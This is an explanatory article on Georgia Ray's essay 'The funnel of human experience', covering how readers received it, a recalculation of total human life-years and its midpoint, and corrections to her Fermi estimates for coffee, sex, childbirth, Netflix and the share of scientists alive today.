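# Georgia Ray's "The funnel of human experience": how much of human life has been lived recently

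## What the essay claims and how it was received

"The funnel of human experience" is a short essay in which Georgia Ray adds up all the years that humans have lived and works out when those years fell. By her count, half of them came after AD 1309. Ray trained in biosecurity and writes online as eukaryote. She posted the essay on 9 October 2018 on her site, Eukaryote Writes Blog, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members try to improve their reasoning and decision-making.

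### Life-years and births

Ray uses a graph of the human population over time to measure total human experience. A year in which eight billion people were alive contains eight billion years of human life, so the total is the number of people alive in each year, added up over every year so far. This is the area under the population curve. Ray calls one year lived by one person a "human experience year", though "life-year" is a plainer name.

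This is different from the number of people who have ever been born. An invented village shows the difference. Each generation is born forty years after the last and has twice as many births. In the first three generations, half the children die in infancy and the rest live to exactly 60. By the fourth, medicine has improved and every child survives. It is now year 160, and the fourth generation is 40 years old.

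| Generation | Year of birth | Births | Survivors of infancy | Life-years by year 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Second | 40 | 200 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Third | 80 | 400 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Fourth | 120 | 800 | 800 | 32,000 |
| Total | | 1,500 | | 53,000 |

Only the fourth generation is still alive. It accounts for 53% of all births but 60% of life-years, because so many people in earlier generations died very young. That 60% is the village's living share, the part of all life-years so far that people now alive have lived.

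The two totals also have different midpoints, the dates by which half of each has accumulated. The 750th of the 1,500 births comes in year 120, but the village does not reach half of its 53,000 life-years until the middle of year 129. So half of all the living done in the village's 160 years took place in the last thirty or so.

Ray calls the same pattern in the real population the funnel. The human population started tiny and grew huge, so the recent past accounts for a larger share of human experience than of the time humans have existed.

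### What Ray claims, and what she leaves alone

Ray counts 1.65 trillion life-years since 50,000 BC. Half of them were lived after AD 1309, in a little over 1% of the time. People alive in 2018 had lived 15% of the total but made up only about 7% of all births, based on the figure of 110 billion births that Ray uses elsewhere in the essay. The gap between the two shares is therefore wider than in the village. These figures reflect Ray's correction of an arithmetic error that readers found in the first version.

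Ray also puts a number on the phrase "living memory". The oldest living person at the time was Kane Tanaka, born in 1903, and 28% of all life-years had been lived since her birth. That 28% includes the 15% lived by people alive in 2018, because everyone else then alive was younger than Tanaka. The other 13% or so was lived after her birth by people who had died by 2018.

Ray then uses the total to make Fermi estimates, which are rough figures reached by multiplying a few plausible guesses. If people spend 0.45% of their lives having sex, for instance, then humanity has spent 0.45% of 1.65 trillion years on it, or more than seven billion years. She makes similar estimates for drinking coffee, giving birth, worshipping the Greek gods and watching Netflix. By her figures, humanity has spent about ten times as long worshipping the Greek gods as watching Netflix, about 100 times as long having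 sex, and about 1,000 times as long drinking coffee.

Ray then writes, "I'm not sure what this implies," and makes four remarks, none of which amounts to a thesis. They concern history lessons, science, evolution (where she thinks the funnel is no guide) and living memory.

The essay has since appeared alongside material that might suggest it covers more than it does. Ray doesn't discuss how many people may live in the future or what anyone owes them, which is the subject of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. She also draws no conclusion from the fact that she, or the reader, happens to be alive now. Such conclusions are called anthropic reasoning, and the closest thing to it on the page is a comment under the blog version from a reader who felt "a little less anthropically lucky to have existed now". Ray mentions AI only at the end, where she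 recommends an explainer on the subject from the website Wait But Why, along with two posts by Luke Muehlhauser on the Industrial Revolution.

### Readers, bloggers and a bestseller

LessWrong's moderators promoted the essay to the site's "curated" section. In a notice under the LessWrong version, a moderator gave three reasons. The moderator valued attempts to understand big trends from first principles while staying close to the available data and common experience. Ray had quickly fixed errors that readers pointed out, which the moderator thought deserved a reward. The moderator also found the post low on "trying to convince me of something" and more like a shared exploration.

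Curation was a moderate honour. In a discussion of the site's later review of its posts, a member of the LessWrong team quoted an earlier statement that the curated section, though the highest reward the site then had, "just isn't actually that high a bar". But the moderator later stood by the curation notice, adding that knowing what fraction of human experience is happening now helps people form good intuitions about scientific progress and the general rate of change.

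One reader calculated that 1.65 trillion years of human experience is about 119 times the age of the universe, and that the people now alive together add the equivalent of another age of the universe roughly every two years. Another reader asked what share of all pig and chicken experience had taken place on factory farms. Someone guessed "most" in reply, but didn't calculate it.

A commenter called shminux raised a more basic doubt, asking what such a total could mean. Someone replied by explaining why the figure was relevant, but another reader objected that the question was whether a simple aggregate of human experience can exist at all, however useful it would be. The doubt is fair when applied to the word "experience", but it has little force against the arithmetic. Life-years can be added together, just as epidemiologists add person-years. But a newborn's year and a pensioner's year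 each count as one in Ray's total, and the method doesn't measure how much either of them experienced, so her figures are safest as statements about time lived.

Outside the forum, people mostly quoted the essay's figures. A post of the same title on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog of Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, reproduced the list from Netflix to coffee, the two main percentages and a line about how many of the world's PhDs are alive today. Cowen added a dry remark about productivity. He had found the essay through The Browser, an article recommendation service, and credited it to "eukaryote at LessWrong".

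Ray reports two further uses of the essay. One was in an October 2018 article in UnHerd, a British opinion magazine, about liberals' hostility to the past. The other was in David Wallace-Wells's book on climate change, *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), which Penguin Random House's *An Interview with David Wallace-Wells* (2021) describes as an instant bestseller. Ray says the book cites the LessWrong copy and gives the author as "eukaryote", which she takes as evidence that "you can put anything in a book". She does not say which of her figures either writer used.

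### The 2018 Review

Ray gave that account as part of LessWrong's first annual review, in which members looked back at posts from 2018 at least a year later. The organisers wanted to counter the influence of short-term popularity and to produce a book.

The review had three stages: nominations, written reviews and a vote. The announcement initially required only "sufficient" nominations, then set a minimum of two, on the grounds that two people liking a post enough to say so meant much more than one. Each member had 500 points to use in the vote, and the number of points needed rose faster than the weight of the vote. According to figures in the discussion of the results, a vote of weight −6 took 24 points, and one member used 465 points to give a single post a vote of −30.

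Ben Pace reported the results in *2018 Review*. Of 430 eligible members, 59 voted on 75 posts, and 39 people had written 120 reviews. Pace published a top 15 overall, a top 15 from the 55 posts not about AI, and a top 10 from the 20 posts about AI. Ray's essay is on none of these lists.

The median post received 17 votes, and Pace estimated that two or three people with moderately strong views could move a post about ten places. He considered the ranking reliable to within roughly that margin.

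The book appeared at the end of 2020 as *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a boxed set of five pocket-sized volumes. According to its preface, quoted in William Gasarch's *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), the forum's review had narrowed more than 2,000 posts to 44. The table of contents does not include the funnel essay, but it does include another piece by Ray, "Spaghetti Towers", which GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end for the forum, lists under the name eukaryote.

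The editors did include essays on related subjects, among them Katja Grace's "Why Did Everything Take So Long?". According to Gasarch's summary, Grace examines why humans existed for some 44,000 years before anyone invented the wheel. Ray's way of counting is directly relevant to that question, because few people were alive for most of that time, so the wait makes up a much smaller share of human history in life-years than in calendar years.

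### Ray's review of her own essay

The organisers encouraged authors to review their own work, and Ray's 2020 review was cheerful and a little rueful. She was most pleased that other people had cited the essay. She wrote that she had hoped to offer a fact that others could use for many purposes, and they had done so.

This led her to advise writers to make up a name for any new and specific concept they describe. Her main reason, which she credits to the blogger Malcolm Ocean, is that a name makes a concept easier to talk about. A distinctive phrase is also easy to search for. Ray only found out that a bestseller had cited her when she set up Google alerts for her phrase.

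Ray had also grown more curious about the lives in the older part of the funnel. She had been reading *The Frugal Housewife*, an American household manual from the early 1800s, which advises mothers to teach their children to knit from the age of four and to keep the whole family knitting in any spare moment. Ray found this horrifying, but saw that it might have been necessary to stay warm through a New England winter. "I prefer 2020," she concluded. To get a sense of daily life around the midpoint, she suggested the Society for Creative Anachronism, a medieval re-enactment club whose members brew, sew and make soap as well as fight with swords.

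In the review, Ray also defends rough numbers. She explains that many of her posts consist of looking for a set of figures and making a lot of assumptions, after which "you have some plausible numbers". She thinks nobody needs a qualification to do this, provided they show their reasoning and include the right caveats. The first version of the essay is a fair test of that view. Its total was too large even for a world that had held eight billion people for the whole 50,000 years, but a reader could see the error because Ray had shown her working, and she corrected it.

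Ray herself was "actually a little embarrassed" about the population data, which begin in 50,000 BC, although humans existed well before then. She thought those earlier populations were probably too small to affect the result much, but she did not estimate how many life-years she had left out. She invited anyone with the patience for it to find better numbers.

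## How the total is calculated and how well it holds up

Ray calculated her total from a short list of population estimates by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington, DC, and the statistics website Our World in Data. Her count starts in 50,000 BC. Estimates exist for only some dates since then, so any such calculation requires assumptions about how the population changed between them.

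### Adding up the years

The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) publishes its estimates in an article, *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which it has revised several times since 1995. The 2018 version, published seven months before Ray's essay, starts with two people in 50,000 BC and puts the population at 5 million in 8000 BC, 300 million in AD 1 and 7.5 billion in 2017. PRB assumes that the population grew at a constant annual rate between each benchmark and the next.

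Steady growth makes the sum easy. If a population grows from P1 to P2, then:

life-years = (P2 − P1) ÷ ln(P2/P1) × number of years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and everything before the multiplication sign is the average population over the interval. Between 8000 BC and AD 1, for instance, the population grows by 295 million, to 60 times its starting size. Since ln 60 is 4.09, the average population is 295 million ÷ 4.09, or 72 million. Over 8,000 years, that makes 576 billion life-years.

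A plain average of 5 million and 300 million is 152.5 million, which gives more than twice as many life-years. That average is too high because a steadily growing population is near the low end of its range for most of the period. On PRB's assumption, the world had only 39 million people in 4000 BC, halfway through the interval. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* shows that the same shortcut, applied to births, raises an estimate of the number of people ever born from 93 billion to more than 140 billion.

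Applied to all of PRB's benchmarks, the formula gives these results:

| Interval | Population at start and end (millions) | Life-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000–8000 BC | two people to 5 | 14 |
| 8000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 300 | 576 |
| 1–1200 | 300 to 450 | 444 |
| 1200–1650 | 450 to 500 | 214 |
| 1650–1750 | 500 to 795 | 64 |
| 1750–1850 | 795 to 1,265 | 101 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,265 to 1,656 | 73 |
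| 1900–1950 | 1,656 to 2,516 | 103 |
| 1950–1995 | 2,516 to 5,760 | 176 |
| 1995–2011 | 5,760 to 6,987 | 102 |
| 2011–2018 | 6,987 to about 7,600 | 51 |
| Total | | 1,918 |

The total is 1.92 trillion life-years, about 16% more than Ray's 1.65 trillion. The midpoint is around AD 1030, about 280 years earlier than hers.

### The extra zeros

The first version of the essay gave a total of 2.23 quadrillion life-years. A LessWrong reader called jeff8765 pointed out that even 8 billion people living for 50,000 years would make only 400 trillion, and suspected that the total had three extra zeros, which Ray confirmed.

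On the blog, a reader called esrogs found the same mistake in the essay by comparing two of its claims. At the time, it said that half of all experience had come since about 1300, but that people now alive had lived only 0.01% of the total. If the population had stayed constant since 1300, each of those 720 or so years would hold about 0.07% of all experience. Living people have lived roughly 30 years on average, which would make their share about 2%. Population growth multiplies that by about five, so the answer should be near 10%. Ray's corrected figure was 15%.

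Ray first thought that the midpoint had moved to 1432, then found that it had not moved. Multiplying every year's life-years by 1,000 doesn't change the midpoint, because both halves grow equally. The living share was wrong because it compared a realistic number of years lived by people now alive with a hugely inflated total. Dividing 2.23 quadrillion by 1,000 gives 2.23 trillion, not 1.65 trillion, so Ray must also have changed something else, but she doesn't say what.

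### Ancient populations and the midpoint

Ray's total and the PRB sum agree almost exactly for the period after 1309. PRB's benchmarks give 0.83 trillion life-years for that period, and half of Ray's total is also about 0.83 trillion. The difference comes from earlier times, for which PRB's benchmarks give about 1.08 trillion life-years and Ray's data give about 0.83 trillion. Presumably the Our World in Data figures in Ray's dataset give lower populations for the ancient world.

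Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a more recent estimate, does the same. It comes from a personal project that samples lives at random from human history, and it relies on HYDE, a database of historical population maps, which has 232 million people in AD 1. The author thinks anything from 180 to 300 million is possible, partly because a Chinese census of AD 2 recorded nearly 60 million people and the Roman Empire probably had another 45 to 60 million. PRB's 300 million is at the top of that range. The gap widens further back, with Random Lives having 110 million people in 1000 BC, while steady growth between PRB's benchmarks implies 180 million.

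Dividing the births in the Random Lives table by its birth rates gives the number of life-years. Adding the well-documented populations since 1950 directly brings the total to about 1.8 trillion by 2026, with a midpoint around AD 1300. PRB's benchmarks, extended to the same year, give just under 2 trillion and a midpoint around 1100.

The midpoint is so sensitive because the medieval population was small, so each calendar year added few life-years. Ray's sum has about 0.26 trillion fewer life-years before 1309 than PRB's. To balance the two halves, the midpoint has to move forward by half that difference, or 0.13 trillion life-years. With only about 450 million people alive, the medieval world took nearly 300 years to add that many.

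For the same reason, the midpoint keeps moving later. Humanity now adds about 8 billion life-years a year, which raises the halfway mark by 4 billion, roughly what people lived in nine years of the Middle Ages. Ray's midpoint of 1309 would therefore be around 1380 by now. Another recalculation, the undated web page *A timeline of human experience*, gets 1.7 trillion life-years and a midpoint of 1300. That supports Ray's total, but its figures run to about 2025, so its midpoint is some decades earlier than hers would be for the same date.

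Most of these calculations support the claim that half of human experience has happened since the late Middle Ages, though PRB's gives an earlier date. The year 1309 is much too precise for estimates like these.

### Does it matter when humanity began?

Readers on both sites objected to Ray's starting date. One noted that 50,000 BC is roughly when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways, and that anatomically modern humans had existed long before then. Another cited fossils from Morocco that are about 300,000 years old.

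The missing period is several times longer than the one Ray counts, but very few people were alive at any time during it. Random Lives starts 200,000 years ago and has 2.9 billion births before 10,000 BC. At its birth rate of 33 per 1,000, that gives about 0.09 trillion life-years. Starting 300,000 years ago would add perhaps another billion births, or 0.03 trillion life-years. Ray's total already includes 0.014 trillion from PRB's benchmarks for 50,000 to 8000 BC, so counting all of prehistory would add roughly 0.1 trillion, or 6%. *A timeline of human experience* assumes an average of 600,000 people over nearly 300,000 years, which would add about 0.15 trillion, or 9%.

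Either change would lower Ray's living share by only about one percentage point, so she was right that the earlier populations were too small to matter much to the total or the shares. The midpoint is again the exception, since an extra 0.1 trillion life-years at the beginning would move it more than a century earlier.

These prehistoric figures are guesses. Random Lives found no global population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, so it uses figures worked out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from genetic, archaeological and ecological studies. It says that "Claude mostly guessed" the population of each continent, and that the results may, with luck, be within a factor of two of the truth. Even doubling them would add only 0.09 trillion life-years.

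The growth formula is also unreliable over such long intervals. Applied to the Random Lives figures of 100,000 people 200,000 years ago and 4.4 million in 10,000 BC, it gives 0.21 trillion life-years, more than twice what the births imply. In the estimate behind those births, the population evidently stays small for longer than it would under steady growth.

### The living share and living memory

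The number of years lived so far by people alive today is the population multiplied by its mean age. Dividing that by all human life-years so far gives their share of the total.

Ray's essay ends with the "fun fact" that the average living human is 30.4 years old. This is probably a median, the age that half the population is above and half below. The peer-reviewed study *How many old people have ever lived?* (Sánchez-Romero, Ediev and colleagues, 2017) put the mean age at 30.9 in 2010, and its age table implies a median of about 28.4. The world's population was ageing, so the mean in 2018 was almost certainly no lower than 30.9, which is already above Ray's figure.

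The distinction makes little difference here. If the 7.6 billion people alive have a mean age of 30.4, they account for 14% of all human experience. Ray's 15% fits a mean age of 32 or 33, though she may well have calculated it another way.

By 2026 the population had reached 8.3 billion. If the mean age is now about 33, living people have lived a combined total of about 274 billion years. Ray's total for all humans has grown to about 1.71 trillion years, so their share has risen to 16%. The share is 15% using the Random Lives total and 14% using PRB's benchmarks.

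The study by Sánchez-Romero and colleagues points to a lower figure than Ray's. They reconstructed the world's population by age since 50,000 BC, using a model that fits population sizes, births and life expectancies together. Their aim was to test a claim that half of all people who ever reached 65 are alive today, and they found that the share in 2010 was between 5.5% and 9.5%. Their table also lists how many people ever reached each age, and adding up these numbers gives the total life-years lived. The total to 2010 is about 2.1 trillion with PRB's historical populations and 2.3 trillion with an older set by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who estimated that 87 million people were already alive around 4000 BC. If these totals are extended to 2026, people alive today have lived 11% or 12% of all life-years. Ray's 15% is therefore towards the top of a plausible range, though the range is fairly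 narrow.

"Living memory" also starts later now. Kane Tanaka has died, and the oldest person with a verified age is Ethel Caterham, who was born in Hampshire, England, on 21 August 1909, according to CP24's *World's oldest person Ethel Caterham celebrates 117th birthday* (2026). She still held the title on 20 November, according to Haberler's *Ethel Caterham kaç yaşında?* (2026).

In Ray's figures, the 28% of life-years lived since Tanaka's birth comes to about 0.46 trillion. Counting from Caterham's birth instead removes about 0.01 trillion, and the years lived since the essay appeared add about 0.065 trillion. The share since Caterham's birth is therefore around 30% of the new total. It would be 28% using PRB's benchmarks, which give slightly fewer life-years for the twentieth century. The share has held steady or risen a little because fewer than 2 billion people were alive during the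 years removed, compared with about 8 billion during the years added.

### How many people have ever been born?

Counting births also requires assuming a birth rate. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) uses 80 births per 1,000 people per year until AD 1 and 60 from then until 1750, and multiplies the life-years in each interval by that rate. The 576 billion life-years between 8000 BC and AD 1 thus become 46 billion births. The 2022 version of PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which starts in 190,000 BC, gives a total of 117 billion births, with just under 7% of those people alive.

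That table contains two errors. When PRB moved the start back, it raised the population in 50,000 BC from two people to 2 million, but left the number of births between then and 8000 BC at 1.1 billion. Steady growth from 2 million to 5 million would produce about 11 billion births. The row above lists 7.9 billion births, but the same method gives 1.6 billion. Correcting both would raise the total to about 121 billion.

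The birth rates matter far more. PRB chose such high rates because it believes life expectancy at birth was only 10 to 12 years for most of history, so people needed to have many children for the species to survive. Its only evidence is an estimate for Iron Age France, for which Random Lives found no scholarly source. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest a life expectancy of 20 to 25 years, skeletons from medieval Japan suggest 24, and studies of recent hunter-gatherers suggest about 30. Random Lives therefore assumes 24 years for farming populations, or 42 births per 1,000 people per year, and arrives at 66 billion births, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. Nearly 13% of those people are alive now.

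If PRB kept its population figures but assumed 42 births per 1,000 people before 1750, its total would fall from 117 billion to about 79 billion. That would close three-quarters of the gap with Random Lives. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the smaller ancient populations in Random Lives.

Another check is to divide life-years by births, which gives the average number of years that everyone ever born has lived so far. Ray's 1.65 trillion life-years and 110 billion births give an average of 15 years, which is very low even allowing for huge infant mortality. The Random Lives figures give 27. The personal website has better evidence here than the established research organisation, although it is a weaker authority.

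Ray estimates that people alive today account for 7% of births but 15% of life-years, which makes them look exceptionally experienced compared with people in the past. With 66 billion births, the figures are about 13% and 15%, so most of the contrast came from PRB's assumption about how early people used to die.

Both birth counts are within the range that demographers take seriously. Cohen (2014), in *Is the fraction of people ever born who are currently alive rising or falling?*, listed estimates published since 1682 that ran from 20 billion to more than 5 trillion, and considered 50 to 150 billion plausible. He also showed that the fraction rises when the living population grows by a larger percentage each year than the number of people ever born. On 2013 figures, it was rising if more than 12.1 billion people had ever been born, and every estimate he listed is above that number. The fraction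 will fall once the world's population stops growing.

This dispute does not affect Ray's total, because life-years depend on how many people were alive, not on how quickly they died and were replaced. The two birth counts differ by nearly a factor of two, but the life-year totals from the same two sources are within about 10% of each other.

### Why another estimate is twice as large

The largest total, 3.7 trillion life-years, comes from Fabiano and Clare's *The scope of human experience*, a research note for William MacAskill's book about longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The note also estimates the time spent on sex, coffee and childbirth.

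Fabiano and Clare multiply PRB's births by life expectancy, which is a sound method if the two are consistent. But they reject PRB's very short lifespans as implausible while keeping the births PRB derived from them. For AD 1 to 1200, they multiply 26.6 billion births by 28 years and get 745 billion life-years, which requires an average population of 620 million. Yet the PRB table they reproduce gives a population of 300 million at the start of the period and 450 million at the end. If people lived to 28 on average, populations of that size would have produced only about 16 billion births.

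The same mismatch doubles the estimate of life-years between 8000 BC and AD 1, from 0.58 trillion to 1.2 trillion. Fabiano and Clare also repeated their calculation with the short life expectancies implied by PRB's model, which reduced their total to 2.5 trillion. Even that is too high as a count of years already lived, because multiplying births by life expectancy includes years that people now alive haven't lived yet.

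Fabiano and Clare's note also puts living people's share of all life-years at 15%, but this doesn't confirm Ray's figure because it includes the years that living people can still expect to live. The 7.8 billion people alive in 2020 had so far lived about 250 billion years, or roughly 7% of the note's 3.7 trillion.

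## How the years were spent, and the lessons Ray draws

Ray put the total at 1.65 trillion life-years, then estimated how many of them people had spent on six activities. She printed her inputs next to each answer, so readers can repeat the calculations. The last column of the table gives the results her inputs actually produce.

| Activity | Ray's inputs | Ray's result (years) | Recomputed (years) |
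|---|---|---|---|
| Having sex | 0.45% of all life-years | 7.45 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Drinking coffee | 500 billion cups a year × 15 minutes × 100 years | 52 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Giving birth | 110 billion people × ½ women × 12 pregnancies × 15 hours | 1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Worshipping the Greek gods | 10 million people × 1 hour a day × 1,000 years | 417 million | 417 million |
| Watching Netflix | 14 million hours a day × 5 years | 30 million | 2.9 million |
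| Drinking coffee at Waffle House | 1.3 million cups × 20 minutes | 50,000 | 49 |

Ray's inputs give the printed results for sex, childbirth and worship, apart from some rounding. The printed results for Netflix and Waffle House are 10 and 1,000 times larger than the inputs give, but the errors are in the inputs. Netflix reported that its members watched more than 140 million hours a day in 2017, ten times the number Ray typed, and five years at that rate is 29 million years. Waffle House, an American chain of all-night diners, has served "well over a billion" cups of coffee, according to SAH Archipedia's *Waffle House Museum*. It pours 58 million a year, according to KTVU's *Waffle House turns 70* (2025), so Ray's 1.3 million cups would last about eight days. Using 1.3 billion cups gives Ray's printed result of 50,000 years.

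The main coffee figure is wrong. At 15 minutes a cup, drinking 500 billion cups a year takes 5.2 billion days, or 52 billion days over ten years. That is about 140 million years, roughly a thirty-sixth of the figure Ray printed. She probably forgot to convert days into years and also dropped a zero.

This reverses the essay's comparison of coffee and sex. Ray wrote that people had spent ten times as long drinking coffee as having sex, but by her own inputs they have spent about five times as long having sex as drinking coffee. Her other two comparisons keep their order, with 18 times as long spent having sex as worshipping the Greek gods, and 14 times as long worshipping the gods as watching Netflix. The last ratio is shrinking, though. Netflix viewers add nearly 6 million years of viewing every year at the 2017 rate, which would have brought their total to about 76 million years by 2026.

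In a comment on the blog version, a reader pointed out a different problem with the childbirth sum. Ray assumed 12 pregnancies per woman because so many infants died. But she applied that number to half of everyone ever born, including the girls who died as infants, which gives 660 billion births for 110 billion people. The reader suggested counting one birth per person instead. At 15 hours each, that gives 188 million years, about a sixth of Ray's figure and less than the total for worship. If only 66 billion people have ever been born, the lower of the recent estimates, the total is 113 million years.

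### Why another estimate puts coffee first

Fabiano and Clare also estimated the years spent on these activities, though their total of 3.7 trillion life-years is too high. They put coffee at 3 billion years and sex at 700 million, in the same order as Ray's original estimates.

Their coffee estimate is closer to hers than it looks. They start from the 168 million 60-kilogram bags that the world consumed in 2019, assume that people since 1850 have averaged half of that year's consumption per head, and allow 10 grams a cup. Over the 780 billion life-years they count since 1850, this comes to about 51 trillion cups. Ray's century of 500 billion cups a year comes to 50 trillion. Nearly all the difference is in the drinking time, for which Fabiano and Clare allow 30 minutes a cup. Their count of life-years is inflated here too. PRB's population figures give only about 520 billion since 1850,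 which would cut their coffee total to 2 billion years. (They also put coffee at 0.8% of all life-years, but 3 billion out of 3.7 trillion is 0.08%.)

The two estimates of time spent having sex differ tenfold. Ray's 0.45% matches the result of a marketing survey of more than 9,000 people in nine countries by the sportswear company Reebok. The survey's figure was 117 days in a life of 25,915 days. If that share held throughout history, everyone who ever lived, including babies, would have averaged six and a half minutes of sex a day.

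Fabiano and Clare work from births instead. They combine a figure of about 130 sex acts a year for married couples of fertile age with data on how quickly couples conceive without contraception, and get 142 acts per pregnancy. Around 35% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, which raises the figure to 220 acts per live birth. At 7.4 minutes per act, for two people and 117 billion births, the total is 700 million years, or about 17 seconds per person per day.

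Neither figure is believable. Fabiano and Clare's is too low because their method counts only the sex it takes to conceive, which leaves out sex during pregnancy, after menopause or with contraception. Ray's is too high judging by Fabiano and Clare's own sources, where fertile married couples have sex 2.5 times a week, for a total of 18.5 minutes. For Ray's percentage to be right, people of all ages would have to average 45 minutes a week. If half of the life-years Ray counts were lived by people who had as much sex as those couples, the total would be 1.5 billion years.

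William MacAskill, the philosopher for whose book Fabiano and Clare did their research, published the same number in his New York Times essay *The Case for Longtermism*. He estimates that people have spent 1.5 billion years having sex and 250 million giving birth, out of a total of roughly four trillion.

| Activity | Ray, corrected | Fabiano and Clare | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.4 billion | 700 million | 1.5 billion |
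| Coffee | 1.4 billion | 3 billion | not given |
| Childbirth | 188 million | 137–659 million | 250 million |

By Ray's total and her assumption that a cup of coffee takes 15 minutes to drink, people have spent more time on sex than on coffee if they have averaged more than about a minute and a quarter of sex a day. If a cup takes 30 minutes, the threshold is two and a half minutes. Nobody knows the historical average well enough to say whether it exceeds either threshold, so it is unclear which activity has taken more time.

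The childbirth range is easier to narrow. Fabiano and Clare's lower figure assumes 10.6 hours of labour for births before 1950 and 6 hours for births since. Their upper figure assumes the earlier labours were five times as long, an average of 53 hours, which is hard to believe. The remaining estimates fall roughly between 100 and 250 million years.

Fabiano and Clare's hardest estimate concerns slavery, and they describe it as work in progress. They report 850 million life-years lived in slavery, "nearly a quarter of all life-years". They presumably meant 850 billion, which would be about 23% of their total. Even that figure looks wrong. They say that more than a fifth of enslaved life-years fell in the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, which held less than a tenth of all life-years. Combined with the 23% share, this implies that close to half of all people alive in those centuries were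 slaves, which would need a very broad definition of slavery.

Fermi estimates this loose can separate activities that differ by a factor of 50, such as sex and Netflix, but can't reliably rank activities within a factor of ten of each other. For example, Ray's figure for the Greek gods assumes 10 million worshippers, though she notes that the worship spread well beyond Greece. The Roman Empire had perhaps 50 million people, and counting that many for half of the thousand years she assumes would triple the total to about 1.25 billion, almost as much as coffee. The activities also overlap, since people drink coffee while they work or talk, so adding their totals together would count some time twice.

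The coffee estimate illustrates the funnel even after correction. People have drunk coffee on a large scale for only a century or two, yet the hours they have spent on it are comparable to those all generations have spent on sex. This is possible because, by PRB's figures, about a quarter of all life-years have been lived since 1850.

### History lessons

Ray used to be annoyed that her school history classes spent so long on the Middle Ages and later periods, when so much had happened earlier. The funnel partly changed her mind. She still blames Eurocentrism for some of the imbalance and grants that recent events have clearer consequences today, but she now thinks the emphasis reflects, to some degree, "how much history there is".

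If a history course of 100 lessons were divided by life-years, using PRB's population figures, 31 lessons would cover everything before AD 1, 34 would cover AD 1 to 1650, 9 would cover 1650 to 1850, 9 would cover 1850 to 1950, and 17 would cover the time since 1950. About 60 of the lessons would fall after AD 500, so giving more than half the course to the Middle Ages and later is roughly proportionate, but giving half to the twentieth century is too much.

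The same principle does not support a course centred on Europe. Going by its census of AD 2, China then had between a fifth and a quarter of the world's people, so lessons on that period would have to give it a similar share.

Ray also complains that schools teach major events and neglect daily life. She had spent plenty of time learning about the Greek gods, very little on childbirth and almost none on coffee. Her corrected figures weaken these examples. They show that people have spent about three times as many years on coffee as on the gods, down from 125 times in the essay, and more than twice as many on the gods as on childbirth. MacAskill gives better examples. He estimates that people have spent about 60% of all human time living as farmers and 20% raising children. These shares are so large that an error the size of the one in the coffee calculation would be obvious, and few school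 courses give either subject a comparable share of time.

### Are 90% of scientists alive today?

Ray thought science was even more concentrated in recent times than human experience as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had reported that 90% of all the PhDs who ever lived were still alive. From this she concluded that most scientific thought is "happening in parallel rather than sequentially". She first credited the statistic to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Cowen copied the line before she corrected it.

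The FLI page is Eric Gastfriend's paper *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, and its evidence, as Ray wrote, is about PhDs. Gastfriend collected the numbers of doctorates granted in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. The American series began in 1900, but most of the others went back only to 1999, so he extended them backwards in a straight line to each country's first PhDs. He then assumed that people earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80. On that basis, only people who graduated from 1959 to 2012 were still alive, and they made up 90% of the total. He left out scientists from before 1900, whom he expected to be few. He also had no data for Germany or France, where doctorates were well established early in the twentieth century, and including them would probably lower the share a little.

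Gastfriend traces the claim to a 1961 book by Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science. The version on Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes* comes from Price's *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and gives 80 to 90%, "using any reasonable definition of a scientist". According to the foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, people have quoted the line so often that new readers may think Price was quoting someone else. Wang and Barabási still use the same range in *Big Science* (2021).

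It has stayed true for so long because it follows from steady growth. If the number of new scientists doubles every D years, and each lives for L years after qualifying, then:

share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

Gastfriend found a doubling time of about 18 years, and his assumed ages make L equal to 53, so the formula gives 87%. With Price's doubling time of 15 years, it gives 91%. The answer is the same in any decade, as long as the growth continues. Baker and Powell (2024) report in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* that published output has kept growing, with the number of articles doubling every 10 to 15 years since 1900 and rising by 8% or 9% a year since 1980.

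Living scientists account for a smaller share of scientific work than of scientists, because most are partway through their careers, while dead scientists have finished theirs. If everyone works from 27 to 65 and numbers double every 18 years, living scientists make up 87% of all scientists but have put in only about 75% of the working years. "In parallel" overstates the case, because living scientists include people who graduated more than fifty years apart, and the younger ones have built on what the older ones found. Price's own explanation is more accurate. He said that a scientist looking back at the end of a normal career would find that 80 to 90% of all scientific work had happened during it.

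### The dispute over PhDs

Under the LessWrong version, the commenter Said objected to treating PhDs as a measure of scientific thought at all. Said noted that Democritus and Francis Bacon had no doctorates. Said's mother, a teacher and administrator, had a doctorate in education, but she had earned it because it raised her pay, and nobody had ever expected her to do science. Said also suspected that a very large fraction of people with doctorates did no scientific thinking.

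Ray conceded that PhDs were a poor proxy but defended the 90% figure as reasonable. She replied that the share of doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had grown from 58% in 1974 to 75% in 2014. She added that a richer world could support more people in research, including women, who had largely been shut out. She offered to say "formal scientific thought" instead.

Said had also named Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Ray answered that Mendeleev did have a doctorate. Said replied that it dated from 1865, by which time Mendeleev had been doing important research for years. Another reader pointed out that the 1865 degree was a higher qualification, and that Mendeleev had received the Russian equivalent of a PhD in 1856. Ray was right about Mendeleev, but this doesn't affect the example of Democritus.

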